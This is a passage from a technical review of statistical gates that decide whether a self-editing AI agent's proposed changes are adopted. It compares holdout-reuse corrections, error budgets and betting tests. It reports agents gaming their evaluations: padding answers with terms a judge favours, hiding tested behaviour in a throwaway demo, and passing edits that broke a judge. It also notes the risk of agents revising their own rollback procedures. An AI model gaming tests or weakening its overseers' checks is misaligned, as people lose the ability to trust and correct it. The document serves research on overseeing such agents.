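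In some runs, the agent found a good policy and then overwrote it. In one run of Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks, the self-score stayed near 1 while the true score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2.

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The model keeps its own tests for debugging, but a hidden audit decides whether to adopt the candidate. The audit plays a fixed set of games with the candidate $c$ and the incumbent $s$, and accepts the candidate if

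$$A(c)\ge A(s)-\max\big(m,\;\rho\,|A(s)|\big),$$

where $A$ is the audit score, and $m$ and $\rho$ set how large a fall the gate tolerates. The model learns only whether the audit accepted its candidate. After a rejection, the system restores both the previous policy and the previous tests.

A pilot experiment on Breakout gave each method the same number of proposals. The results are averages over four models.

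| Method | Final true score | Fall from the run's best score | Candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Self-written tests with rollback | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

Rollback based on the model's own tests provided 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL gained over no protection. For one of the four models, it did slightly better than SEAL, at 16.4 compared with 16.2. All three methods reached similar best scores, so most of the benefit came from not overwriting good policies. This is good evidence that rollback is useful in practice, even when a poor test triggers it. The hidden audit's additional 1.5 points are less certain because this was a small pilot on a single game.

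Guo and colleagues tried stricter rules for self-written tests in a separate Breakout experiment, which didn't equalise the number of proposals. One rule allowed only changes that made the tests stronger, and another required the policy to beat a trivial baseline. Each rule gave a lower average than no protection for four of the six models.

Another version of the experiment revealed the audit scores to the model after a rejection. SEAL did better with the scores hidden for five of the six models and equally well for the sixth. The largest difference was between an average of 35.1 with hidden scores and 12.7 with revealed ones. These results fit the argument for keeping the scores secret, but each average came from only three runs, and the best and worst of the three runs that averaged 35.1 were 52 points apart.

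SEAL doesn't provide a PAC-style guarantee. It has no declared probability of false acceptance, and its audit uses the same games in every round. Its acceptance rule is designed to block clear regressions, so it also accepts edits that have no benefit or do slight harm. Small losses could accumulate because each edit is compared only with the latest incumbent. If the rule tolerated a fall of 5 per cent, ten edits that each used the full allowance would lower the audit score by about 40 per cent.

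In one longer run, SEAL accepted an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the run ended with the worse policy. By contrast, a theorem bounds the probability that the gate in ZayxShawn's experiments falsely accepts any given candidate, though it doesn't bound that probability over a whole run.

### AI judges

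A language model can also act as a reviewer, but if it only reads an edit, it has the same difficulty as a person in predicting the edit's effects. In Wahi's system, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit to the prompt and a third grades the draft. Simple mechanical checks can reject an edit that the grader approved, and the system then measures the edited prompt on actual cases. Over about 50 iterations, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the grader had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

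A team can also use an AI judge to score the agent's answers. If the scores lie in a fixed range and the tasks are fresh, the guarantee applies to the judge's scores, but not to the actual quality of the answers. One of Wahi's judges favoured explanations that contained certain terms. The optimizer added a standard preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding faults. A fresh holdout marked by the same judge would probably confirm that gain, because the judge would favour the same terms there.

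A judge that is being improved needs its own holdout set. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80 per cent of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54, only 51.9 per cent matched exactly. Another model had produced most of the reference scores in the full set, so this result measures agreement with humans only indirectly.

Wahi uses a separate holdout for the largest suite and argues that one result is evidence of improvement on unseen cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. But a rise of 10.5 points on the holdout is a net gain of only two cases. Even if the new prompt had passed two cases that the old one failed and lost none, the sign test would give $p=0.25$.

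### What the controls are good for

Human review is most useful when a valid test measures the wrong thing. In an early version of Wahi's system, an edit replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, so the software substituted a 3 out of 5 for each one. These constant scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's own, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The automatic gate chose the broken prompt, and only a human audit revealed the fault.

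*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents asked to build a software library. When the agents could use the tests while working, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. A reviewer could discover this by checking whether the demonstration used the library, without seeing any holdout task. Ganesan's system allows such a check by holding a self-modification for human review, instead of installing it, when it produces an unusually large gain. Because this review can only block the edit, it doesn't weaken a statistical guarantee.

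Before anyone knows whether a candidate is good, a sandbox limits harm that the score may omit. Even candidates that the gate will reject need a sandbox, since they have to run during the test. A sandbox also limits the harm from rare disasters, which a test of ordinary length will probably miss.

Rollback is needed because even a valid gate sometimes accepts a faulty edit. Restoring the previous version promptly can keep later work from building on the fault. Among the stages in *FeatureArc* that ended with a passing self-test, 52.7 per cent also passed the hidden tests, but only 24.5 per cent did so when the preceding stage had failed. Some of that difference may arise because the projects with early failures were harder.

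Recovery requires a complete copy of the earlier version, including its memory and tools, and a rollback procedure that the agent can't change. Pu and colleagues warn that an agent that can revise that procedure may undermine later oversight, and they cite a survey that found little evidence of successful repair across successive versions. Rollback also doesn't undo what the agent did outside its own files, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's data.

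## Can the same holdout be used again?

A self-editing agent may propose hundreds of candidates, and confirming even one modest gain can take thousands of tasks. Few teams can produce enough new tasks for every candidate, so most loops test them all on the same set, as the maths agent does with its 40 problems.

### How luck accumulates

Testing many candidates makes it more likely that at least one worthless candidate passes. If the proposer fixes all the candidates before anyone draws the tasks, the Bonferroni correction controls this risk by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With 102 candidates, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/102, or about 0.0005. The probability of any false acceptance then stays within 5 per cent, even if every test uses the same tasks.

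The correction fails when earlier results shape later candidates. Suppose the holdout has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a proposer writes 101 rules that answer each question according to a hash of its text. These answers are meaningless, so every rule is right on half of all new questions. On the holdout, each rule's score differs from 500 by chance, typically by about 13. The proposer learns only whether each rule scored above or below 500. It reverses the answers of those that scored below, so that all 101 rules now score slightly above 50 per cent on the holdout, and submits their majority vote as its final candidate.

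This candidate scores about 60 per cent on the holdout but still 50 per cent on new questions, because the vote combines 101 small chance advantages on the holdout. An incumbent that guesses would disagree with the candidate on about 500 holdout questions, and the candidate would be right on about 300 of them. The sign test gives a $p$ of about 0.000005, far below the corrected level of 0.0005, so the candidate passes even though the correction counted all 102 tests.

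The correction did not account for the $2^{101}$ different final candidates that the 101 yes-or-no results could have led to. The holdout results determined which one was selected, so the final candidate was fitted to the holdout. Sun and colleagues call this adaptive dependence. They distinguish it from picking the best candidate within a round and from repeated testing, which both cause errors even with fresh tasks.

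### New tasks, noisy answers and leaderboards

Drawing new tasks for every test removes the problem, and the used tasks can then serve as development data. However, 200 rounds with 2,000 tasks each would need 400,000 tasks. Dividing an existing holdout is a poor substitute, because each smaller test can reliably detect only larger gains. With 2,000 tasks and a 10 per cent disagreement rate, a single test at the 5 per cent level reliably detects a gain of about 1.9 points. If ten tests get 200 tasks each and share the permitted error equally, the gain must be about 7.7 points.

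Other methods reuse the same tasks and limit what their results reveal. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) implements as the Thresholdout algorithm. When someone asks for a candidate's average score, the algorithm compares the averages on the development data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the development average, which the proposer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

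Candidates that do equally well on both sets therefore use little of the budget, while those that overfit the development data use it up. The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing one holdout task can change the probability of any sequence of answers by only a limited factor. For $n$ tasks and a noise level $\sigma$, that factor is at most

$$e^{2B/(\sigma n)}.$$

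With 10,000 tasks, a budget of 20 and a noise level of 0.01, it is about 1.5. The answers contain little information about any single task, so a proposer has little to fit.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The paper proposes a related mechanism for the narrower case where researchers form their hypotheses on a separate exploration set and use the holdout only to confirm them. This is close to what an acceptance gate needs.

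Machine-learning competitions have the same difficulty, because entrants submit repeatedly and adjust their models to the leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a starting score of 50 per cent and a margin of 5 points, almost none of the 101 hash rules would change the leaderboard, so the proposer would not learn which to reverse.

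The Ladder's guarantee covers the best score so far, not the score of every submission. This let Blum and Hardt avoid an earlier hardness result, which rules out such algorithms under a notion of accuracy that looks very similar. They also tested the method on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

This protection needs a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error within $\epsilon$ takes a number of examples of order $M/\epsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $M$ is the number of accounts an entrant controls. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for a single fixed candidate. If ten copies of an agent share their notes and each has its own leaderboard on the same holdout, they are equivalent to one entrant with ten accounts, so $M$ is 10.

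### Counting the possible histories

REUSE, the gate that Sun and colleagues propose, reveals less than a leaderboard. In each round, it compares $K$ candidates with the incumbent on the same $n$ tasks, and it tells the proposer only which candidate it adopted, if any. The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

1. The holdout is independent of the starting agent, the development data and the proposer's random choices.
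2. The holdout influences later candidates only through the adoption decisions.

A public benchmark violates the first assumption if the agent's underlying model was trained on the benchmark's answers. Zhang and Li's self-editing language model violates the second because its later sessions can look up earlier candidates' results on the gate.

Under these assumptions, the possible candidates form a tree. Suppose the proposer submits one candidate per round. The first doesn't depend on the holdout. The second depends on whether the gate adopted the first, so there are two possible second candidates and four possible third ones. Nobody has to write them down, because given the proposer's data and random choices, each history of decisions determines one candidate and one incumbent, whatever tasks the holdout contains. Three rounds therefore involve seven possible comparisons, and a correction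 that covers all seven is valid even though the run will carry out only three.

The tree soon becomes too large for equal division, so REUSE gives more of the permitted error to histories with few acceptances. Before round $t$, the number of histories with exactly $p$ acceptances is

$$H_{t,p}=\binom{t-1}{p}K^p,$$

because the acceptances can fall in any $p$ of the earlier rounds and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates. REUSE tests each candidate in round $t$ at the level

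$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{K\,H_{t,p}}\cdot\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

The factor of $K$ accounts for the candidates in the current round. The last two fractions are weights that divide the permitted error among the rounds and among the possible numbers of acceptances. Adding up the levels over every round, history and candidate gives

$$\sum_{t\ge1}\sum_{p=0}^{t-1}K\,H_{t,p}\,\delta_{t,p}=\alpha\sum_{t\ge1}\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\sum_{p=0}^{t-1}\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}\le\alpha,$$

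since each set of weights adds up to 1. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every edit that the gate adopts during the whole run is therefore a real improvement. The team doesn't have to decide in advance how many rounds there will be, because the sum covers them all.

Take round 10 after two acceptances, with one candidate per round and $\alpha=0.05$. The weights are $1/110$ and $1/12$, and the two acceptances could have fallen in the nine earlier rounds in 36 ways. The level is

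$$\frac{0.05}{110\times12\times36}\approx 0.00000105,$$

or about one in a million. With 2,000 tasks and a 10 per cent disagreement rate, the smallest gain that the gate reliably detects is about 3.8 points. If the versions disagree on exactly 200 tasks, the candidate must win 135 of them, while 113 wins would be enough in an ordinary single test at the 5 per cent level.

The same formula shows how the requirement grows. All rows assume 2,000 tasks, 10 per cent disagreement and one candidate per round.

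| Round | Earlier acceptances | Level | Smallest reliably detected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0 | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2 | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | 3.8 |
| 200 | 0 | $6.2\times10^{-7}$ | 3.9 |
| 200 | 5 | $1.2\times10^{-17}$ | 6.3 |

The level falls quickly, but the detectable gain grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the level's logarithm. In round 10, reusing all 2,000 tasks is far better than splitting them into ten parts at the start, which would raise the threshold to 7.7 points. Acceptances raise the requirement more than rejections do, because an unbroken series of rejections can occur in only one way, while acceptances could have fallen in many different rounds.

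Sun and colleagues also prove that much of this increase in required evidence is unavoidable for gates that adopt a candidate when a standardised gain exceeds a threshold. Their proof constructs a proposer that sees only the gate's decisions. The proposer attaches a meaningless feature, comparable to a hash rule, to a small real improvement. Adopting the candidate is therefore correct, but the gate does so only if the feature happens to score well on the holdout, so each acceptance identifies one lucky feature. The proposer eventually submits a candidate that gives all the lucky features more weight and contains no new improvement. The gate will almost certainly adopt it unless the required evidence has risen with the number of acceptances at roughly REUSE's rate. The construction uses graded scores, so the proof doesn't cover every gate with pass-or-fail tasks.

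### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset of forest plots, where the task was to recognise one type of tree cover from features such as elevation and soil. They used a conventional classifier rather than an agent. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggested up to eight changes to the classifier's settings. The experiment used 50,000 examples for training, 20,000 for development and either 2,000 or 10,000 for the reused holdout. The researchers used another 50,000, which no gate could access, to estimate the true effect of every adopted change.

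The table shows the average final gain over the starting classifier, in percentage points, and the total acceptances over 30 runs. An acceptance counts as false if it brought no gain on the final 50,000 examples, so chance could mislabel a few acceptances with very small effects.

| Gate | Gain, 2,000 tasks | Acceptances (false) | Gain, 10,000 tasks | Acceptances (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: highest positive gain | 7.04 | 390 (75) | 7.19 | 426 (71) |
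| 5 per cent level for each candidate | 6.45 | 193 (4) | 7.23 | 243 (3) |
| Bonferroni: 5 per cent divided by 1,600 tests | 2.35 | 38 (0) | 6.90 | 194 (0) |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 97 (0) | 7.19 | 177 (0) |

REUSE made no false acceptances, but it didn't produce a better classifier than the simpler greedy gate. With 2,000 tasks, 75 of the greedy gate's 390 acceptances were false, yet its average final gain was 7.04 points, against 7.02 for REUSE. The greedy gate's worst acceptance lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points, and later changes made up for such losses. REUSE's advantage was that it reached the same accuracy with a quarter as many acceptances, all of which brought a measured gain. That would matter more if people had to review and maintain every change, or if a false acceptance did more harm.

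The gates also differed in how they obtained their candidates. REUSE's proposer improved a draft on the 20,000 development examples before submitting it. In ten further runs with 2,000 tasks, the gate tested only about four submissions per run. The $t$ in its formula counted those tests, not all 200 rounds, so the levels stayed fairly high. Accepted submissions also gained about 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the greedy gate, and larger gains are easier to confirm.

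When Sun and colleagues instead tested one candidate in every round, REUSE still made no false acceptances, but it accepted only one change per run with 2,000 tasks and 3.3 with 10,000. The Bonferroni gate also had no drafts, so its poor result with 2,000 tasks is weak evidence that REUSE's higher gain came from the way it divides the permitted error.

To isolate the effect of the test itself, Sun and colleagues ran a further trial in which they cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening, so more bad drafts reached the gate. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine drafts that brought no gain. A version that adopted every draft without testing made six false acceptances. Final accuracy again did not differ significantly.

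REUSE can also put a lower bound on the total gain by comparing the final classifier directly with the first one, using a separate error allowance. With 2,000 tasks, this bound averaged 3.1 points, while the measured gain was 7.02. With 10,000 tasks, it averaged 5.3 points. The bound did not exceed the measured gain in any of the 60 runs.

### Is control of each candidate enough?

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, controls the error for each candidate separately and doesn't correct for reuse of the holdout. ZayxShawn acknowledges that reuse invalidates naive estimates but objects to the usual remedies because an agent rarely has a supply of fresh labelled tasks, and a Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests in advance and can miss real gains. ZayxShawn says that controlling the error of each decision at 5 per cent is sufficient in practice, and treats the effect of reuse across rounds as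 "an empirical matter, not a theoretical claim".

Sun and colleagues reply that the guarantee for a single candidate also depends on independence. PACE's theorem assumes that a candidate no better than the incumbent wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, given the results so far. The majority vote of hash rules breaks this assumption because it wins 60 per cent of its disagreements on the reused questions, despite being no better than guessing. PACE allows a test to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so it is safe to watch one candidate's results as they arrive, but this doesn't make it safe to build the next candidate from them.

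The reply is right about the theorem, which covers a later candidate only if the candidate is independent of the tasks used to test it. But the Covertype results give some support to the practical claim. The gate that tested each candidate at the 5 per cent level was a fixed-sample imitation of PACE. Its proposer could see the holdout scores, yet only 4 of its 193 acceptances were false with 2,000 holdout tasks, and only 3 of 243 with 10,000. With 10,000 tasks, this gate also had the highest final gain in the table.

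How well this result generalizes depends on the proposer. The Covertype experiment's proposer chose ordinary settings, such as decision tree depth, and had little scope to combine chance patterns. A proposer that can write any code could build the majority vote deliberately, and a long search might arrive at something similar by keeping whatever raises the score. However, REUSE's weights cover a run of any length, so the objection that a Bonferroni correction needs a known number of tests doesn't apply to it.

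### Drawing from a fixed pool

A gate can draw a new random sample from a large pool for every test, as Wu and colleagues did in their ImageNet-100 run. If the gate fixes the candidate before the draw, the test is valid whatever the candidate's history, but the certificate applies to the average score on the pool.

A candidate that contained the answers to every task in the pool and failed all others would pass each test with a perfect score. The certificate would be true, because it only describes performance on the pool. Extending the claim to new tasks requires the candidate to be independent of the pool's contents as well as of the latest draw, and every published result weakens that independence. In the ImageNet-100 run, about 39 per cent of the second attempt's draws would be expected to repeat an image from the first. After dozens of rounds, nearly all draws would be repeats.

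Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, try to allow for this in a gate called TRUST. In each round, it draws tasks from a fixed pool and afterwards returns them. Before each draw, it calculates $\zeta$, the probability that the next task will be one that a test has already used. It rescales the paired difference to run from 0 to 1 and raises the limit that the results must exceed from $b$ to

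$$b+\zeta\beta,$$

where $b$ is the limit without reuse and $\beta$ is an allowance for the bias that reuse causes. If half the remaining tasks have been in earlier tests, the gate adds half the allowance.

An unused task can't have influenced the candidate, so it still behaves like a fresh draw from the whole distribution. For used tasks, Gao and colleagues assume in their proof that an unacceptable candidate's expected result is at most $b+\beta$, whatever has happened in the run so far. Once every task in the pool has been used in a test, $\zeta$ is always 1 and the guarantee depends entirely on this assumption. Their experiments probably reached that point early, since they had 30 rounds and 200 validation tasks for each benchmark.

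Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 on the rescaled range, which allows for inflation of 2 points in the original paired difference. The hash rules produced inflation of 10 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't show how to determine $\beta$ from data. They explain that the right value depends on the feedback, since a list of failed tasks may cause more bias than a summary of common errors.

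In their trials on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, an average of 23 per cent of the edits accepted without the correction brought no improvement. The share was 10 per cent with $\beta=0.01$ and zero with $\beta=0.03$. The final gain was 11.0 points without the correction and highest, at 11.6, with $\beta=0.01$. A larger allowance makes any gate stricter, so these results don't show that either value was large enough to satisfy the assumption.

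### Why overfitting is often mild

The hash rules show how much a determined proposer can extract from a holdout, but ordinary research seems to overfit much less. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews several studies of heavily reused benchmarks. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Schneider and colleagues found that tuning model settings often caused overfitting, which was usually mild but sometimes led to settings worse than the default.

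One explanation is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates that could score well by luck. Bertran and colleagues add another explanation, based on compression. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but the resulting method can often be described by a short list of familiar choices. Only a limited number of methods have such short descriptions, which reduces the chance that one of them scores well by luck.

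Langford's margin for a choice among many candidates makes this precise if every message has the same weight. Let $\mathcal M$ be a finite set of possible messages, fixed before anyone sees the holdout, each of which determines one model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured loss of every such model differs from its true loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

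REUSE uses the same kind of counting and treats each history of decisions as a message. The hash rules have $2^{101}$ possible messages and 1,000 questions, so the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 19 points, which is larger than the false gain of 10 points.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with AI agents on eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling. An explorer agent trained models and could repeatedly check their scores on a validation set. Whenever it reached a new best score, another agent condensed the method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the model from that prompt and the training data, without seeing the validation set or the explorer's code. With 32 tokens, the fresh agent came within 5 per cent of the explorer's result, or did better, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

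The formal guarantee covers only the reproduced model, and it is loose for prompts. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is about 20 points, because the formula counts every possible string of tokens. So the successful reproductions are better evidence for the explanation than the guarantee is.

The bounds were tighter when the explorer learned only whether each model beat the best so far. It did at least as well this way as with full scores on all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 queries and seven improvements, and the margins at 95 per cent confidence ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The scores on validation and unseen data actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

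The same agents overfitted badly under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. For some tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on unseen data. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and they also failed on 6 of the other 64. A team could check an agent's edit to itself the same way, by asking a fresh agent to rebuild the edit from a short description and comparing the original and rebuilt versions on the holdout.

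These experiments used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, while many agent loops reuse a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. An edited prompt can also contain far more than 32 tokens of information about those tasks, as the reviewer's ten added instructions did.

A gate can wrongly accept many edits even when overfitting is mild. In the Covertype experiment with 2,000 tasks, the greedy gate's final classifier gained only 0.43 points more on the holdout than on unseen data after 200 rounds with visible scores. Yet about one in five of the gate's acceptances was false. The final score was nearly right because it combined several large gains, but many individual edits had effects too small to distinguish from chance.

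## How is the error limited over a long series of edits?

Errors accumulate over a run even if every test is valid and uses fresh tasks. If a proposer submits 100 useless edits and the gate tests each at the 5 per cent level, the gate may adopt five of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of adopting at least one useless edit is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4 per cent.

### Three error targets

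ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, controls the error only for each candidate, usually at 5 per cent, so each further useless edit can raise the expected number of false acceptances by up to 0.05.

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the probability that a run contains any false acceptance at all. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate.

TRUST, from Gao and colleagues, limits the average share of accepted edits that are unacceptable:

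$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right]\le q.$$

Here $R$ is the number of edits the gate accepts in the run, and $F$ is the number of those that are unacceptable. An edit is unacceptable if it lowers population performance by a tolerance $\varepsilon$ or more. With $\varepsilon=0$, this is the usual definition of a false acceptance. If the gate accepts nothing, the share $F/R$ counts as zero.

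The same gate can meet some of these targets and fail others. Suppose 80 of 100 edits are useless and the other 20 are good enough to pass every time. A gate that tests each edit at the 5 per cent level will accept about four useless edits, or a sixth of all the edits it accepts. That meets PACE's target and would meet a 20 per cent limit on the share of accepted edits that are useless. But 98 per cent of such runs contain at least one false acceptance.

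If every edit is useless, every acceptance is false, so the share of false acceptances is 1 whenever the gate accepts anything. Limiting the average share is then as strict as limiting the chance of any error. The limit applies only to the average over possible runs, so a single run with two acceptances can easily have one that is false.

### Dividing an error budget

The run-level guarantee follows from adding up the error probabilities of the individual tests. Let $\alpha_k$ be the level of the $k$-th test, set before its results are known, and let $\Delta_k$ be that candidate's real gain. A valid test falsely accepts the candidate with probability at most $\mathbb{E}[\alpha_k]$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

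$$\Pr(\text{any false acceptance})\le\sum_{k}\Pr(\Delta_k\le 0\text{ and accept})\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\alpha_k\Big]\le\delta,$$

provided that the levels never add up to more than $\delta$. Wu and colleagues give this argument as their main theorem. It doesn't require the tests to be independent of one another, as long as each is valid given everything that came before it.

One suitable schedule is

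$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

In the sum, each negative term cancels the next positive one, so the first $K$ levels add up to $\delta\,(1-\frac{1}{K+1})$, which stays below $\delta$ however long the run lasts. If the designer knows the number of tests in advance, the Bonferroni correction is simpler because it gives each test an equal share. A harmonic schedule, in which the level is proportional to $1/k$, also requires a known maximum number of tests, but it declines more gently than the first schedule. The table shows the levels for a total budget of 5 per cent.

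| Schedule | Test 1 | Test 10 | Test 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of 100 tests | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Harmonic, at most 100 tests | 0.0096 | 0.00096 | 0.000096 |
| $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, any number of tests | 0.025 | 0.00045 | 0.000005 |

As in REUSE, the index $k$ counts only the tests that the gate starts. If development data eliminate 90 of 100 proposals, the gate tests the last of the remaining ten at the tenth level instead of the hundredth.

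If the score and the distribution of tasks stay the same throughout, the theorem also implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the incumbent's population performance never falls. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves a related result for gates that give a lower bound on each gain. These bounds can be added, so if three accepted edits have lower bounds of 2, 3 and 1 points, the final agent is at least 6 points better than the first. The probability that this conclusion is wrong is at most the sum of the error probabilities of all the steps in the run.

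### Testing by betting

Most of the tests described so far need a sample size fixed in advance. If someone checked an ordinary sign test after every task and never ran out of tasks, a worthless edit would eventually pass.

PACE and TRUST avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each task, it stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of its current wealth on the candidate beating the incumbent. If $X_i$ is the paired difference on task $i$, the wealth after $n$ tasks is

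$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

With pass-or-fail tasks and PACE's stake of one half, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The wealth stays the same if both versions pass or both fail. Starting from 1, two wins, a loss and another win bring the wealth to 1.5, 2.25, 1.125 and about 1.69.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. Suppose the gate stops when its wealth first reaches 20. If this happened with probability above 5 per cent, the expected wealth at stopping would exceed $20\times0.05=1$, which is impossible. In general, the probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ (Ville's inequality). The gate can therefore check its wealth after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

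This argument also requires a known limit on the loss, because it fails if the wealth can become negative. The wealth can't become negative here, since no paired difference is below $-1$ and the stake is less than the whole wealth.

At the 5 per cent level, the wealth has to reach 20, which takes eight straight wins, because $1.5^8$ is 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, and with two losses it needs 11. At the tenth level of the schedule above, the wealth has to reach 2,200, which takes 19 straight wins. A candidate that wins three quarters of its disagreements typically needs about 23 disagreements to reach 20 and 59 to reach 2,200.

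The stake also determines which improvements the test can detect. With a stake of one half, a loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 per cent of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60 per cent is a real improvement, but this test would accept it less than half the time, even with unlimited tasks. With a smaller stake, the test can detect smaller gains but takes longer to confirm large ones. The gate can also divide its initial wealth among several stakes and use the total, but it can't pick the most successful stake afterwards.

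### PACE on small language models

ZayxShawn tested PACE on the maths agent, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All rounds used the same 40 problems, and the theorem doesn't cover this reuse.

In one experiment, the initial prompt contained a harmful instruction, so the proposer could make one large improvement by removing it. The results below are averages over five runs per model. An edit counts as false if it did not improve accuracy on the 120 separate audit problems, and as harmful if it lowered that accuracy.

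| Model and gate | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

PACE found the planted improvement every time and accepted nothing else. Because it could stop early, it used about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than the greedy gate. But a paired test with a fixed sample size led to equally good decisions, so the results support statistical testing in general more than betting in particular. The 20-point advantage with the larger model is uncertain, because the greedy gate's result had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs.

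Such a large gain is easy to detect. When ZayxShawn used a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate gained 18. PACE also accepted only ten edits in the main experiment. Even if those decisions were independent, zero errors in ten is compatible with a true error share of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers were made partly random. Over three runs per model, the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of these were false according to the audit. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the smallest model but didn't change with the largest. PACE accepted a total of only two edits across all nine runs. ZayxShawn found the same pattern on another set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, although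 all the agents used models from one family.

ZayxShawn also tried a gate that adjusts its levels over the run to limit the share of false acceptances. At a strict setting of 1 per cent, it missed the planted improvement entirely. This is why PACE doesn't correct for the number of edits, but the result covers only this correction.

### Limiting the share of bad edits

TRUST makes its tests less strict as the number of accepted edits grows, because one bad edit among ten is a smaller share than one among two. It divides the total $q$ into slices $c_t$, one for each round, and tests the candidate in round $t$ at the level

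$$\alpha_t=c_t\,(R_{t-1}+1),$$

where $R_{t-1}$ is the number of edits accepted so far. There is also a fixed maximum level. With $q=0.30$ and 30 equal slices, the level is 1 per cent before any acceptance and 5 per cent after four.

To see why this works, consider a bad edit accepted in round $t$. The run will end with at least $R_{t-1}+1$ acceptances, so this edit adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to the final share. The test accepts a bad edit with probability at most $\alpha_t$. Its expected contribution is therefore at most

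$$\frac{\alpha_t}{R_{t-1}+1}=c_t,$$

and the slices add up to no more than $q$.

A language model may enlarge or shrink each slice of the error budget after reading the candidate and the history, but before seeing the results of the new test. Misjudging a candidate wastes part of the budget but does not weaken the guarantee. In one trial, the final score was 44.9 per cent with these adjustments and 43.8 per cent without them, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

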